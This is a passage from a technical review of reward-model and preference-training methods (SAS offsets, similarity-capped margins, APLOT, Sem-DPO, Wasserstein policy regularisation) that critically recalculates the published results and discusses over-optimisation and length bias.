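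They left out two other competing methods, one because it requires training several reward models and the other because it corrects only for length. They also cite *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) without comparing against it. Its method, CROME, uses a large language model to identify which attributes of an answer ought to determine its quality, then uses those attributes to guide the writing and labelling of extra training answers. A comparison would be informative because CROME also targets artefacts in general, but determines relevance using a language model's judgement instead of a reconstruction error.

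### The safety threshold

Strengthening the regulariser made the smaller model steadily worse on Safety. Lu and colleagues attribute this to refusals, which depart from what the user asked for.

They partly remedy this with a threshold, τ, which they set to 0.005. If s_c − s_r is greater than τ, meaning the preferred answer fits the prompt much worse than the rejected one, they switch the offset off and use the ordinary loss for that pair. The results below are for the 2-billion-parameter model.

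| Setting | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 54.82 | 83.24 | 66.18 | 72.46 |
| τ = 0 | 62.06 | 77.97 | 70.09 | 73.94 |
| τ = 0.005 | 58.99 | 79.05 | 71.56 | 74.54 |
| τ = 0.01 | 59.43 | 77.57 | 69.46 | 73.13 |
| τ = 1.0 | 55.26 | 65.68 | 64.43 | 66.83 |

Because the differences in SAS are mostly a few thousandths, τ = 1.0 leaves the offset on for nearly every pair. Accuracy then falls to 66.83%, well below the ordinary model's. The smaller model's improvement therefore depends on switching the regulariser off for the pairs where it conflicts most strongly with the labels.

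The damage at τ = 1.0 goes beyond refusals. Compared with τ = 0.005, the reward model lost as many correct pairs in Reasoning as in Safety. This is evidence against the idea that a conflict between score and label suggests the label is wrong. At least for the strongest conflicts, the reward model did much better when it learned from the label in the ordinary way.

Lu and colleagues describe τ = 0 as having no threshold, which doesn't match the rule. With τ = 0, the offset is off whenever the preferred answer has the higher SAS, so it never weakens a label and only strengthens those that agree with the score. Their discussion supports this reading, because they warn that very small values of τ suppress the information in SAS and very large ones are too permissive.

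A simple case shows how much the two settings differ. Suppose readers split evenly between two answers, and let d be k times the difference in their SAS. If the offset applies to every label, the ideal reward margin in favour of the better-fitting answer is d, as Proposition 1 predicts. If it applies only to labels that agree with the score, the two groups of labels balance when

σ(d − m) = σ(m),

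where m is the margin. This gives m = d/2, so τ = 0 halves the effect of the regulariser in this case.

If τ = 0 means what the rule implies, most of the reward model's improvement came without discounting any label. Accuracy rose from 72.46% to 73.94% at τ = 0, and letting mild conflicts count for less added only another 0.6 points. If Lu and colleagues ran the τ = 0 row with the offset always on, this conclusion does not hold, but then it is hard to explain why τ = 1.0 gave such different results.

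The threshold also produces an odd jump in how much a pair influences training. If the offsets are as large as the printed scores imply, a pair with a difference of 0.0049 has almost no influence, while one with a difference of 0.0051 has its full influence. The method would therefore ignore moderate conflicts but train on the label as usual in the most extreme ones.

These results suggest fairly large offsets, unlike the sweep over k. If the loss used averages and the printed scores were sums, a difference of 0.005 would give the smaller model an offset of only 0.04. Removing offsets of about that size from 7% of the pairs could hardly raise accuracy by almost 8 points. An offset of a few units for a typical pair might fit both sets of results, but the printed figures don't imply an offset of that size.

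Even with the best threshold, the regulariser lowered Safety accuracy by 4.2 points in the smaller model and 1.5 in the larger. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A developer who wanted the gains in reasoning without the loss in safety could apply the offset only to prompts that a separate classifier labels harmless, though the classifier could also make mistakes.

### Tests with longer and drifting answers

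Benchmark accuracy gives little evidence of whether the reward model still rewards artefacts, so Lu and colleagues also tested it on rewritten answers. They had each preferred answer lengthened without changing its content, then had that version shortened again, so that they could compare two rewrites, as Reber and colleagues advise. Another rewrite was longer and drifted slightly off topic. In their example, the off-topic answer to why the Kardashians are so famous ends up discussing how social media has changed people's relationship with celebrities.

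| Accuracy (%) | 2B, ordinary | 2B, SAS | 9B, ordinary | 9B, SAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer version against shorter | 29.8 | 48.2 | 24.6 | 48.0 |
| On-topic version against drifting | 39.8 | 56.4 | 50.0 | 64.2 |

In the length test, neither version is better, so the ideal result is 50%. Lu and colleagues don't state which version counts as correct. Their discussion of length bias implies that it is the shorter one, in which case the larger ordinary model scored the longer version higher about 75% of the time. If it is the longer one, the model had a strong bias towards short answers instead. Under either reading, training with SAS removed nearly all of the bias in both sizes of model, which is the best evidence that the method works as intended.

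The drift test is harder to interpret because, in the printed example, the drifting version is also the longest. A reward model that stopped favouring length would therefore do better on this test even if it were no better at detecting drift. A fairer test would keep the lengths equal. The 64.2% result is also still modest for the property SAS is supposed to measure.

The number of rewrites is also uncertain. Lu and colleagues describe a set of 300 pairs and report these results for the helpfulness part, which would be 100 pairs. A figure such as 24.6% is impossible with either 100 or 300 pairs, but every figure in the table is possible with 500. With 500 pairs, the sampling error would be about 4 points in either direction, and the changes in both tests are much larger than that.

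### Best-of-8 selection

Only one of the experiments used the reward model to choose among newly generated answers. Lu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval-2 and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. A GPT-4 judge then compared it with an answer written by GPT-4. The length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the selected answers would win if both sides wrote at equal length, rose from 48.31% with the ordinary reward model to 49.94% with SAS. The average selected answer became 3% shorter, falling from 1,667 characters to 1,611. The paper reports a raw win rate of 40.99% for both reward models.

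A gain of 1.6 points is about as large as the sampling error on a single win rate from 805 prompts. Some of that error cancels if both reward models scored the same eight answers, but the result is still weak evidence of an improvement. Lu and colleagues also don't report the win rate for answers picked at random, so it's unclear how much either reward model helped.

The experiment optimises too weakly to be a good test of over-optimisation. Best-of-8 corresponds to a divergence of at most 1.2 nats, whereas Gao and colleagues measured best-of-N up to about 10 nats. At 1.2 nats an ordinary reward model usually still improves the answers, so there may have been no decline for SAS to prevent. The experiment also uses only one value of N, so it can't show where answer quality starts to fall as N increases.

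In their experiments with RRM, Liu and colleagues compared their reward models at two values of N, so we can see whether the benefit grows with optimisation pressure. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval-2.

| Selection | Divergence (nats) | Ordinary reward model | RRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 1.2 | 36.87 | 47.68 |
| Best-of-64 | 3.2 | 40.52 | 62.82 |

RRM's lead doubled from 11 to 22 points as N increased. The ordinary model's win rate was still rising at N = 64, so this experiment didn't reach over-optimisation either. The result may differ from the SAS result partly because Liu and colleagues' ordinary reward model had much more length bias to correct. At N = 8, it selected answers averaging 3,072 characters, nearly twice as long as those in Lu and colleagues' experiment.

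Liu and colleagues also used their reward models to label answers for DPO training. The resulting policy had a length-controlled win rate of 52.49% with RRM's labels and 33.46% with the ordinary model's. Lu and colleagues did not train a policy with DPO or reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how a policy would change its answers to suit the new reward, and in particular whether it would find texts that the reward model wrongly treats as close to the prompt. As of early October 2026, nobody seems to have independently replicated the SAS results.

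## Limiting reward margins by the similarity of two answers

A semantic score can also compare the two answers in a preference pair with each other. *Prior Constraints-based Reward Model Training for Aligning Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used one this way two years before SAS. The ordinary loss keeps widening the margin on a pair with only one label, and Zhou and colleagues were concerned that this can lead a reward model to score two nearly identical answers very differently. They cap the margin, with a lower cap for more similar answers.

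The closest earlier method Zhou and colleagues know of is in Meta's Llama 2. Its developers had labellers rate how much better the preferred answer was, then used the ratings to set a margin for each pair. Zhou and colleagues compute their upper limit on the margin from the text, so they need no extra labelling. The SAS offset also changes the target margin, based on which answer fits the prompt better, but it sets no upper limit.

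### Where the margin settles

Let Δ be the reward margin and Δ* the ceiling for that pair. The loss is

loss = −log σ(Δ* − Δ) − log σ(Δ).

The second term is the ordinary loss, and the first grows as the margin approaches the ceiling and passes it. The slope of the whole is

σ(Δ − Δ*) − σ(−Δ).

Since σ always increases, the slope is zero only when Δ − Δ* = −Δ, which gives

Δ = Δ*/2.

If a pair has one label, training widens its reward margin when the margin is below half its ceiling and narrows it when the margin is above that, so the margin settles at half the ceiling however long training lasts.

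Zhou and colleagues derive this loss by multiplying the probability that the margin is above zero by the probability that it is below the ceiling, which wrongly treats the two events as independent. The correct probability that the margin lies between these limits also peaks at Δ*/2, so the error doesn't change which margin minimises the loss.

The ceiling itself is

Δ* = β₁ / (Sim + β₂) + β₃.

Sim is the similarity of the two answers. The three constants are unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. To measure similarity, Zhou and colleagues run the prompt together with each answer through BERT, a language model from 2018, and take the angle between the two vectors. Sim is 1 minus that angle divided by 180°, so a similarity of 0.9 means an angle of 18°. Both texts contain the same prompt, which raises the similarities, and the paper's plots cover only 0.9 to 1.

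The published setting is β₁ = 20, β₂ = 0.001 and β₃ = −15.

| Similarity | Ceiling | Settled margin | Implied preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 4.98 | 2.49 | 92% |
| 0.95 | 6.03 | 3.02 | 95% |
| 0.90 | 7.20 | 3.60 | 97% |

Even for two answers that BERT scores as identical, training aims for a margin of about 2.5, which is equivalent to 92 readers in 100 choosing the same one. The target runs from 2.5 to 3.6 over the plotted range, so similarity has only a modest effect on it. In practice, the method mostly stops margins from growing without limit, and only secondarily trains the reward model to score similar answers about equally.

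### The published results

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. For dialogue they used 10,000 preference pairs from AlpacaFarm, and for summaries they used the comparisons that OpenAI released in 2020. They trained reward models, used them to fine-tune policies with PPO, and had GPT-4 compare each policy's answers with reference answers. They also evaluated the dialogue answers with PandaLM, a smaller model trained to judge answers.

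The experiments include three useful controls. The first replaces the similarity-based ceilings with random ones, the second uses the same ceiling for every pair, and the third replaces semantic similarity with the ratio of the shorter answer's length to the longer one's. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | Ordinary | Random | Fixed | Length ratio | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model accuracy, dialogue | 54.93 | 54.13 | 54.40 | 55.87 | 56.53 |
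| Reward-model accuracy, summaries | 72.20 | 71.70 | 71.70 | 72.50 | 72.60 |
| GPT-4 win rate after PPO, dialogue | 60.13 | 59.75 | 60.71 | 62.30 | 62.61 |
| PandaLM score after PPO, dialogue | 72.73 | 70.81 | 69.34 | 73.52 | 75.91 |
| GPT-4 win rate after PPO, summaries | 70.53 | 50.53 | 52.21 | 71.87 | 72.52 |
| GPT-4 win rate after DPO, dialogue | 60.96 | – | – | 61.11 | 63.91 |
| PandaLM score after DPO, dialogue | 75.64 | – | – | 77.02 | 78.11 |

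The DPO version applies the same ceiling to the difference between the two answers' implicit rewards. This stops DPO from widening that difference without limit on separable pairs. IPO, described earlier, also prevents this, but it uses the same target margin for every pair.

The cosine version beat ordinary training in every row, but mostly by little. The dialogue win rates come from 805 prompts, so the standard error of a win rate near 60% is

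√(0.6 × 0.4 / 805) = 0.017,

or 1.7 points. For the difference between two independent win rates it is 2.4 points. The gains of 2.5 points with PPO and 3.0 with DPO are therefore only slightly larger than one standard error. Some of the error cancels because both policies answered the same prompts, but the paper doesn't give the figures needed to work out how much. Zhou and colleagues also generated the dialogue answers three times at each of several sampling temperatures, and the cosine version had the higher average PandaLM score at all of them. That makes luck in sampling the answers a less likely explanation. It leaves open how much the results would change if they trained the models again.

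The evidence that limiting margins this way makes reward models more accurate is weaker still. Ten combinations of β₁ and β₃ for the cosine ceiling gave dialogue accuracies from 52.26% to 56.53%, and the reported result is the best of them. Six of the ten did worse than ordinary training, which scored 54.9%, and their overall average was 54.7%. An improvement of 1.6 points in the best of ten is about what chance would produce.

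This matters less than it might seem, because the method is meant to control the size of the margins. But the dialogue margins in the paper's plots are all below 0.4, far below any ceiling. At a margin of 0.4, the ordinary push towards a larger margin is 0.40, and a ceiling of 5 reduces it by only 0.01. So small a change seems unlikely to have improved the policy. Perhaps the plots show held-out pairs, and the margins on the training pairs grew much larger over three passes through the data.

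In summarisation, the plotted margins reach 3 or 4, where the ceiling has an effect. For a pair with a margin of 3 and a ceiling of 5, the ordinary term pushes the margin up with a strength of 0.05, and the ceiling pushes it down with a strength of 0.12.

### How much of the gain is semantic

In dialogue, the random and fixed ceilings left the GPT-4 win rate within a point of ordinary training, so having a ceiling doesn't seem enough to explain the gain. The length ratio produced 2.2 points of the 2.5-point gain. Cosine similarity added the other 0.3, which is two or three answers out of 805.

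Length ratio is a crude measure that ignores meaning, and it allows a larger margin when one answer is padded. At the published setting (10, 0.001, −5), the ceiling is 5 for two answers of equal length and 15 if one is twice as long as the other. If a reader prefers a padded answer to a direct answer half as long, the target margin under the length ratio is 7.5 in favour of the padded one. Cosine similarity would probably keep that margin near 3, because the two answers mean much the same. Cosine similarity did not do much better than the length ratio on the GPT-4 measure, although we would expect it to if the benefit came from suppressing artefacts such as padding.

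The other measures favour cosine similarity more. After PPO, the length ratio gained 0.8 points on PandaLM, against 3.2 for cosine. After DPO, the length ratio accounted for almost none of the gain on GPT-4 and about half of the gain on PandaLM. For summaries, it accounted for two thirds of the gain in win rate. In the ten-setting search, however, nine of the ten length-ratio settings gave a more accurate dialogue reward model than ordinary training, compared with four for cosine. The standard errors are too large to estimate how much of the gain is semantic.

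The strangest result is that, in summarisation, the random and fixed ceilings used as controls lowered the reward model's accuracy by only half a point, yet the policies trained on it won about 20 points less often. These ceilings may have been low enough to shrink most of the margins. Shrinking every reward has the same effect as strengthening the KL penalty, so the policy would have stayed closer to its starting point, which had a win rate of 41.83%. The controls' win rates of 50.53% and 52.21% lie between that and the 70.53% of ordinary training, as we would expect if this explanation were right. Readers can't check it, because Zhou and colleagues don't state the ceilings' values.

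The same issue affects the main comparison, because the cosine ceilings may also have shrunk the rewards. Zhou and colleagues don't report comparing the policies at equal KL divergence or tuning the penalty separately for each reward model. A better control for meaning would shuffle the cosine ceilings among the pairs, which would preserve their distribution but remove the information about which answers are alike.

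They also measured each policy only at the end of training, so it's unclear whether the ordinary policy had passed its peak. The results are consistent with less over-optimisation, but they don't show that any over-optimisation occurred.

### Two nearly identical answers, one of them wrong

A ceiling based on similarity can do harm when a small difference in wording matters a lot. Suppose a user asks how much of a medicine to take, and two answers are identical except that one says 10 mg and the other says 100 mg, a dangerous overdose. A reader picks the 10 mg answer. The two answers' embeddings would probably be very close, so assume a similarity of 0.99.

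At the published setting, the ceiling is 5.2 and the margin settles at 2.6. If the reference policy is equally likely to write either answer and the KL penalty strength is 0.5, the optimal policy writes the wrong dose about once for every 180 correct answers. That is too often for medical advice, but the reward model still scores the correct answer clearly higher. Best-of-N would not be affected as long as the ranking stays correct.

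The published setting is fairly safe here because it allows large margins even between similar answers. The margin between two harmless paraphrases with a similarity of 0.99 would also settle at 2.6, in favour of whichever one the reader happened to pick. A developer who wanted to treat paraphrases as nearly equal would need a lower ceiling, such as the one given by β₁ = 20 and β₃ = −19, which Zhou and colleagues also tried. At a similarity of 0.99, that ceiling is 1.2 and the margin settles at 0.6. Under the same assumptions, the optimal policy would then recommend the overdose in 24% of its answers.

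No choice of constants avoids this trade-off, because the ceiling depends only on similarity, which is the same for both pairs. Such cases are common in code and mathematics, where changing one sign or variable name can make a correct solution wrong. A developer could exempt pairs where a program or a careful labeller has found a factual error, but that requires the kind of extra labelling the method was meant to avoid.

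### Later margins based on similarity

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, checked whether more similar answers are closer in quality, using UltraFeedback, a collection of answers that GPT-4 has rated from 1 to 10. Pairs with a larger gap in rating tended to be less similar, but the relationship varied widely, so similarity gives only a poor indication of how much better one answer is. They suggested fine-tuning a similarity model for this purpose but left that to future work.

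In their own training, they replaced each label with a probability that increases with the gap in ratings, so that a pair with nearly equal ratings has a target near 50%. Each margin then settles at a finite value, as it does with a ceiling. When they used the resulting reward models for best-of-N selection, answer quality kept improving as N grew. With ordinary reward models, quality peaked at N = 64, and with the smaller of the two it fell slightly by N = 256. This is closer to a proper test of over-optimisation than anything in Zhou and colleagues' paper, and it supports limiting margins when the limit reflects quality. However, GPT-4 supplied both the ratings and the final scores, which may inflate the method's results. Softening every label by the same amount made a DPO policy worse, scoring 7.12 out of 10, compared with 7.40 for ordinary DPO and 7.53 for their method.

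Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *APLOT*, use similarity in the opposite direction. They argue that reward models struggle to separate similar answers and should work harder on them, so they demand a larger margin when the answers are more alike. Their loss is −log σ(Δ − μ), where μ is the required margin. They calculate μ from a cost,

cost = γ · similarity + (1 − γ) · (1 − σ(Δ)),

which is high for similar answers that the reward model does not yet separate. Accuracy was best with γ near 0.5 and fell when either part dominated.

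The calculation does not quite follow this motivation. For each preferred answer, μ is a weighted average of its costs against all the rejected answers in the batch, including those to other prompts. The weights come from optimal transport, a method that matches two sets of items at the lowest total cost, so higher-cost matches get less weight. With Li and colleagues' settings, a match whose cost is 0.3 higher gets about a twentieth of the weight, other things equal. An answer's own rejected partner shares its prompt and is probably among the most similar in the batch, so it may have little effect on μ.

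Even so, this paper has the best test of over-optimisation for a margin that uses similarity. Li and colleagues trained reward models on 40,000 pairs, used them to select from up to 405 answers to each of 300 prompts, and scored the selected answers with a larger gold reward model. For several of the competing reward models, the gold scores levelled off or declined beyond about 2 nats, while for theirs the scores kept improving up to 5. The gold model and the training pairs both come from the Skywork project, so the gold model may share artefacts with the trained reward models. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of similarity, because the margin depends on the current rewards as well.

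Zhou and colleagues and Li and colleagues both report gains, although one method limits the margin between similar answers and the other enlarges it. Their losses and data differ, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but together they weaken the case for using similarity to set the margin. Part of the benefit may come simply from changing the margins. In Li and colleagues' comparison on RewardBench, requiring a margin of 1 on every pair raised average accuracy from 64.5% to 66.1%, though their own method reached 74.1%.

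Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, return to the view that similar answers need less separation. They prove that a ranking loss can come arbitrarily close to its minimum while the ranking stays wrong, if the model can produce only tiny differences in score for some pairs. Requiring a minimum margin fixes this, but a large minimum would force the model to score near-synonyms far apart. Their version of DPO therefore requires a margin that grows with the semantic distance between the answers. They report that its answers won 58.5% of head-to-head comparisons.

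Because this margin is a minimum, it handles the medicine example better than a ceiling does. The required margin between the two doses would be close to zero, so the loss would be roughly the ordinary one, and training could still push their rewards as far apart as the labels support. But a minimum doesn't stop the margin between two harmless paraphrases from growing.

That growth can be particularly harmful in DPO, which can widen a margin by making both answers less probable. *DPO-Shift* (2025) argues that this often happens when the two answers are similar. To reduce the conflict between similar answers, it multiplies the rejected answer's implicit reward by a factor between 0 and 1, but it does not measure how similar each pair is.

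Another option is to create pairs whose meaning is known to be the same. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, trained reward models to give similar scores to a text and its paraphrase, which amounts to a target margin of zero. This avoids setting the margin limit too high or too low, as long as the paraphrase preserves the meaning. On the hard chat questions in RewardBench, small changes such as typing errors and rewording lowered an ordinary reward model's accuracy from 70.6% to 54.1%. The new model's accuracy fell about half as much, from 66.4% to 57.7%. On safety questions, the new model was less accurate on both the original and the altered versions. When Wu and colleagues used the reward models to improve a policy's answers, the new model's answers won up to 59% of comparisons with the ordinary model's.

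Other researchers set margins without using similarity. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) found that their reward models gave too many pairs a margin near zero, the opposite of the problem Zhou and colleagues saw. They push up any margin below the batch average. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, set the margin from the strength of the preference and adjust for how uncertain people's judgements are on each prompt. One of their variants, which also corrects for length, won 68% and 65% of comparisons with ordinary DPO in two evaluations, counting ties as partial wins, and gave shorter answers on average.

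## Semantic terms in the training of the policy

A developer can also build a semantic measure into the training of the policy without changing the preference labels or the reward model. *Sem-DPO* (Mohamed, Khan and colleagues, 2025) gives each preference pair in DPO a weight that depends on meaning. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL penalty in reinforcement learning with a distance that accounts for how similar words are.

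### Weighting pairs when rewriting image prompts

Sem-DPO was made for one narrow task, in which a language model rewrites a user's short description of a picture before it goes to an image model. The rewrites usually add stylistic details, which can make the picture more attractive but can also make it less faithful to the user's request.

Let x be the user's prompt and y the preferred rewrite. A frozen encoder e turns each into an embedding, and the pair's weight is

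w = exp(−α · d), where d = 1 − cos(e(x), e(y)).

The loss is the DPO loss multiplied by w. Mohamed and colleagues set α to 8 and compute the weights once, before training.

In one of their examples, "Realistic robotic spider poster" becomes "Realistic robotic spider poster, highly detailed, digital art by." (The rewrite breaks off there.) If the two prompts have a cosine similarity of 0.95, the weight is exp(−0.4), or 0.67. A rewrite that turned the poster into a neon city with a small spider in it might have a similarity of 0.70 and a weight of exp(−2.4), or 0.09. The first pair would have about seven times as much influence on training as the second. The meaning of the rejected rewrite doesn't affect the weight.

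Suppose these two rewrites compete in 100 pairs, and the neon city wins 80 of them. Ordinary DPO settles at an implicit reward margin of log(80/20), or 1.39, in the city's favour. With the weights, the margin becomes

log((80 × 0.09) / (20 × 0.67)) ≈ −0.6,

so the faithful rewrite now has the higher implicit reward. The weights have changed the margin by −2, which is −α times the difference in d between the two rewrites (8 × 0.25). The same holds for any pair, so the ideal result of Sem-DPO is the ordinary implicit reward minus α · d. This has the same form as Lu and colleagues' Proposition 1, with cosine distance in place of SAS. Sem-DPO therefore amounts to a semantic term in the reward, even though DPO has no separate reward model.

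The calculation depends on some pairs having contrary labels. If every label favoured the neon city, the weight would only slow the policy's drift towards it.

### What the Sem-DPO experiments found

Mohamed and colleagues built the training data from 50,000 prompts, using a language model fine-tuned on examples to write several rewrites of each. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated the images, and ImageReward, a reward model for images, determined which rewrites were labelled as chosen and which as rejected. The team tested the resulting policies on 200 prompts each from COCO, DiffusionDB and Lexica.

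The table gives the average CLIP Score, which measures how similar a picture is to the prompt. CLIP is a model that embeds pictures and text in the same space.

| Language model and test prompts | User's own prompt | Supervised model | DPO | Sem-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B, COCO | 0.260 | 0.236 | 0.256 | 0.262 |
| Qwen-1.5B, DiffusionDB | 0.260 | 0.237 | 0.248 | 0.263 |
| Qwen-1.5B, Lexica | 0.268 | 0.242 | 0.255 | 0.273 |
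| GPT-2, COCO | 0.260 | 0.228 | 0.240 | 0.264 |
| GPT-2, DiffusionDB | 0.260 | 0.208 | 0.243 | 0.253 |
| GPT-2, Lexica | 0.268 | 0.221 | 0.242 | 0.260 |

Sem-DPO had a higher CLIP Score than DPO in every row of the table, by between 2% and 10%, though the abstract claims 8 to 12%. CLIP Score isn't independent of the method, because Sem-DPO's weights also seem to come from CLIP embeddings. No people judged the pictures, but HPS v2.1 and PickScore, which were trained on human choices between pictures, give a better check. Sem-DPO beat DPO by 0.5 to 12% on HPS v2.1 and by 0.4 to 4% on PickScore. In head-to-head comparisons with DPO, Sem-DPO's prompts won 67.3% of the time on HPS v2.1, 57.2% on PickScore and only 53.5% on CLIP Score, the only one of the three meant to measure meaning.

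Mohamed and colleagues argue that DPO makes prompts drift from the user's meaning, but their results don't support this. DPO's CLIP Score is below that of the user's prompt in every row, but it is above that of the supervised model, which was presumably DPO's starting point. DPO also raised HPS v2.1 and PickScore in all six cases. The loss of meaning therefore came from the supervised fine-tuning, and preference training partly reversed it.

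This means the experiment contains no over-optimisation for Sem-DPO to prevent. It also compares the methods at only one endpoint each, with no earlier checkpoints and no variation in β, the DPO constant that limits the policy's movement. Mohamed and colleagues did vary α, and CLIP Score was highest at α = 4, slightly lower at 8, and fell further from 10 upwards, where they think the weights suppress too much of the training signal. These results show how strong the anchor should be, but not whether it holds under greater optimisation pressure. In the peer-reviewed version, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) added a third language model, compared Sem-DPO with several other variants of DPO, and reported the same headline gains.

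### The bound on semantic drift

The paper also claims to prove that Sem-DPO keeps rewritten prompts within a bounded distance of the original. The proof concerns the distance between the user's prompt and the final picture. If G(y) is the picture drawn from rewrite y, and E is its embedding, then

|e(x) − E(G(y))| ≤ |e(x) − e(y)| + ε,

where ε is the largest distance between any prompt and the picture drawn from it. This is the triangle inequality, which holds for every possible rewrite, including the worst ones that ordinary DPO might produce. It would limit drift only if something limited the first term on the right, |e(x) − e(y)|, and the proof doesn't show that training with the weights does so.

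Mohamed and colleagues assume that ε is small, but their own results suggest otherwise. When nobody rewrites the prompt, its similarity to the picture averages about 0.26. Two vectors of length 1 with that similarity are

√(2 − 2 × 0.26) = 1.22

apart, and two completely unrelated ones, at right angles, are 1.41 apart. If CLIP Score is a plain cosine similarity, as its size suggests, ε must be at least 1.2, and the bound says almost nothing.

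### Why the weight doesn't suit question answering

A prompt and its rewrite describe the same picture, so a good rewrite should be close to the original in meaning. The same is true of paraphrases and grammar corrections. A good answer to a question, however, contains information that the question lacks.

The earlier toy example about stale bread shows what would happen. With α = 8, its semantic scores give these weights to a pair in which each answer is the preferred one:

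| Preferred answer | Similarity to the question | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Padded | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Off-topic | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Repeats the question | 0.98 | 0.85 |

The weight works as intended on the off-topic answer. But if a careless labeller preferred the repeated question, that pair would count four times as much as one in which the direct answer was preferred. Even in prompt rewriting, a rewrite that changes nothing gets the highest possible weight, though the harm is small because the user gets the picture they would have got anyway.

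Comparing two answers with each other avoids this problem. *S-SPPO* (2026) does this in self-play, where a policy generates several answers to a prompt and an automatic judge scores them. The judge can confidently pick a winner between two answers that mean exactly the same thing, so the method forces a tie between them.

### What a KL penalty misses

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The KL penalty compares these probabilities token by token, so it does not account for similarity of meaning.

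Na and colleagues illustrate this with a model asked what is in a picture of a small cat. The reference policy would probably output "cat". A policy that outputs "kitten" has hardly changed the answer, while one that outputs "table" is wrong. The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| | Cat | Kitten | Table | KL divergence (nats) | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
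| Reference policy | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy A | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.46 | 0.17 |
| Policy B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 2.46 | 0.85 |

The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Each move counts as the amount of probability moved times the distance between the two tokens, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible total. Suppose the distance is 0.2 between "cat" and "kitten", and 1.0 between "table" and either of the others. Policy A requires moving 0.85 from "cat" to "kitten", which gives 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17. Policy B requires moving the same amount from "cat" to "table", which gives 0.85 × 1.0 = 0.85. The KL divergence is the same for both policies.

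Na and colleagues weight each move by the distance between the two tokens' embeddings, which they take from the reference policy and keep fixed.

### Turning the distance into a penalty

In symbols, the distance is

D = minimum over P of Σ P(i, j) · C(i, j),

where C(i, j) is the cost of moving a unit between tokens i and j, and P(i, j) is the amount moved. The amounts must add up to the policy's probabilities in one direction and the reference policy's in the other. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10 billion such pairs, and training needs a new solution at every position in every answer.

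To make this practical, Na and colleagues subtract a small reward for spreading the moves out, (1/λ) times the entropy of P. The best plan then has the form

P(i, j) = u(i) · e^(−λ·C(i, j)) · v(j),

so the computer has to find only one number, u or v, for each token in each distribution. It starts with every u and v equal to 1, rescales u to match the policy's probabilities, rescales v to match the reference policy's, and repeats. This procedure is called the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm. A larger λ brings the result closer to the true Wasserstein distance, and Na and colleagues use λ = 100. They also keep costs only for each token's 512 nearest neighbours and treat all other moves as infinitely expensive. At each position they consider the 128 most probable tokens under each policy and lump the rest together. With these shortcuts, training takes only 2.5% longer than with a KL penalty.

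The last step is to convert the distance into a penalty on the token that the policy has just written. An optimisation problem of this kind has a second version, called its dual, with the same solution. In the dual, each of the policy's tokens has a price φ(i) and each of the reference policy's tokens has a price ψ(j). No pair of prices may add up to more than the cost of moving between the two tokens, and the aim is to make the total value of the two distributions as large as possible at those prices (apart from the entropy term). The price φ(i) then measures how fast the distance grows as the policy makes token i more probable. The training reward for the nth token is

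R(n) − β · φ(token n),

where R(n) is zero until the last token, which receives the reward model's score for the whole answer.

If we set the penalty for "cat" to zero, the penalty is 0.2 for "kitten" under policy A and 1.0 for "table" under policy B. A KL penalty would replace φ with log(0.90/0.05), or 2.89, for both words.

The paper's derivation has two flaws. Its formula for φ has a minus sign that contradicts an earlier step. The same sign appears in the pseudocode, where it would reward the policy for moving away. The experiments probably used the right sign, because the measured penalties rose and fell with the KL penalty (a correlation of 0.917). Na and colleagues also treat some terms of the dual as constants and drop them. Those terms don't affect the choice of the next token, but they depend on the text so far, which the policy also wrote. Training may therefore give the wrong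 penalty to an early word that leads to large differences later.

### Results against KL and other divergences

Na and colleagues used PPO to train Gemma-2B to summarise Reddit posts (TL;DR) and to answer requests from HH-RLHF. They compared their penalty with the usual KL penalty and with five others that also compare probabilities token by token. For each method they tried eight values of β and kept the best, which is fairer than using one β for all of them. A version of GPT-4 judged the answers. The win rates below are percentages, and MT-Bench is a set of conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10.

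| Penalty | TL;DR, against supervised | TL;DR, against KL | HH-RLHF, against supervised | HH-RLHF, against KL | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 84.8 | – | 82.8 | – | 4.00 |
| Forward KL | 31.6 | 4.0 | 80.8 | 56.4 | 4.25 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 54.0 | 20.4 | 74.4 | 42.4 | 4.20 |
| α-divergence | 72.4 | 30.4 | 79.2 | 52.4 | 4.26 |
| Total variation | 36.4 | 5.2 | 74.8 | 37.6 | 4.07 |
| χ² | 90.4 | 54.0 | 79.6 | 34.4 | 4.14 |
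| Wasserstein | 92.4 | 60.8 | 85.2 | 61.6 | 4.27 |

The Wasserstein penalty did best in every column. Each win rate comes from five rounds of 50 prompts, so the standard error is about 3 points, and a win rate of about 61% against KL is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of prompts. But the figures seem to come from one training run per method, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between runs.

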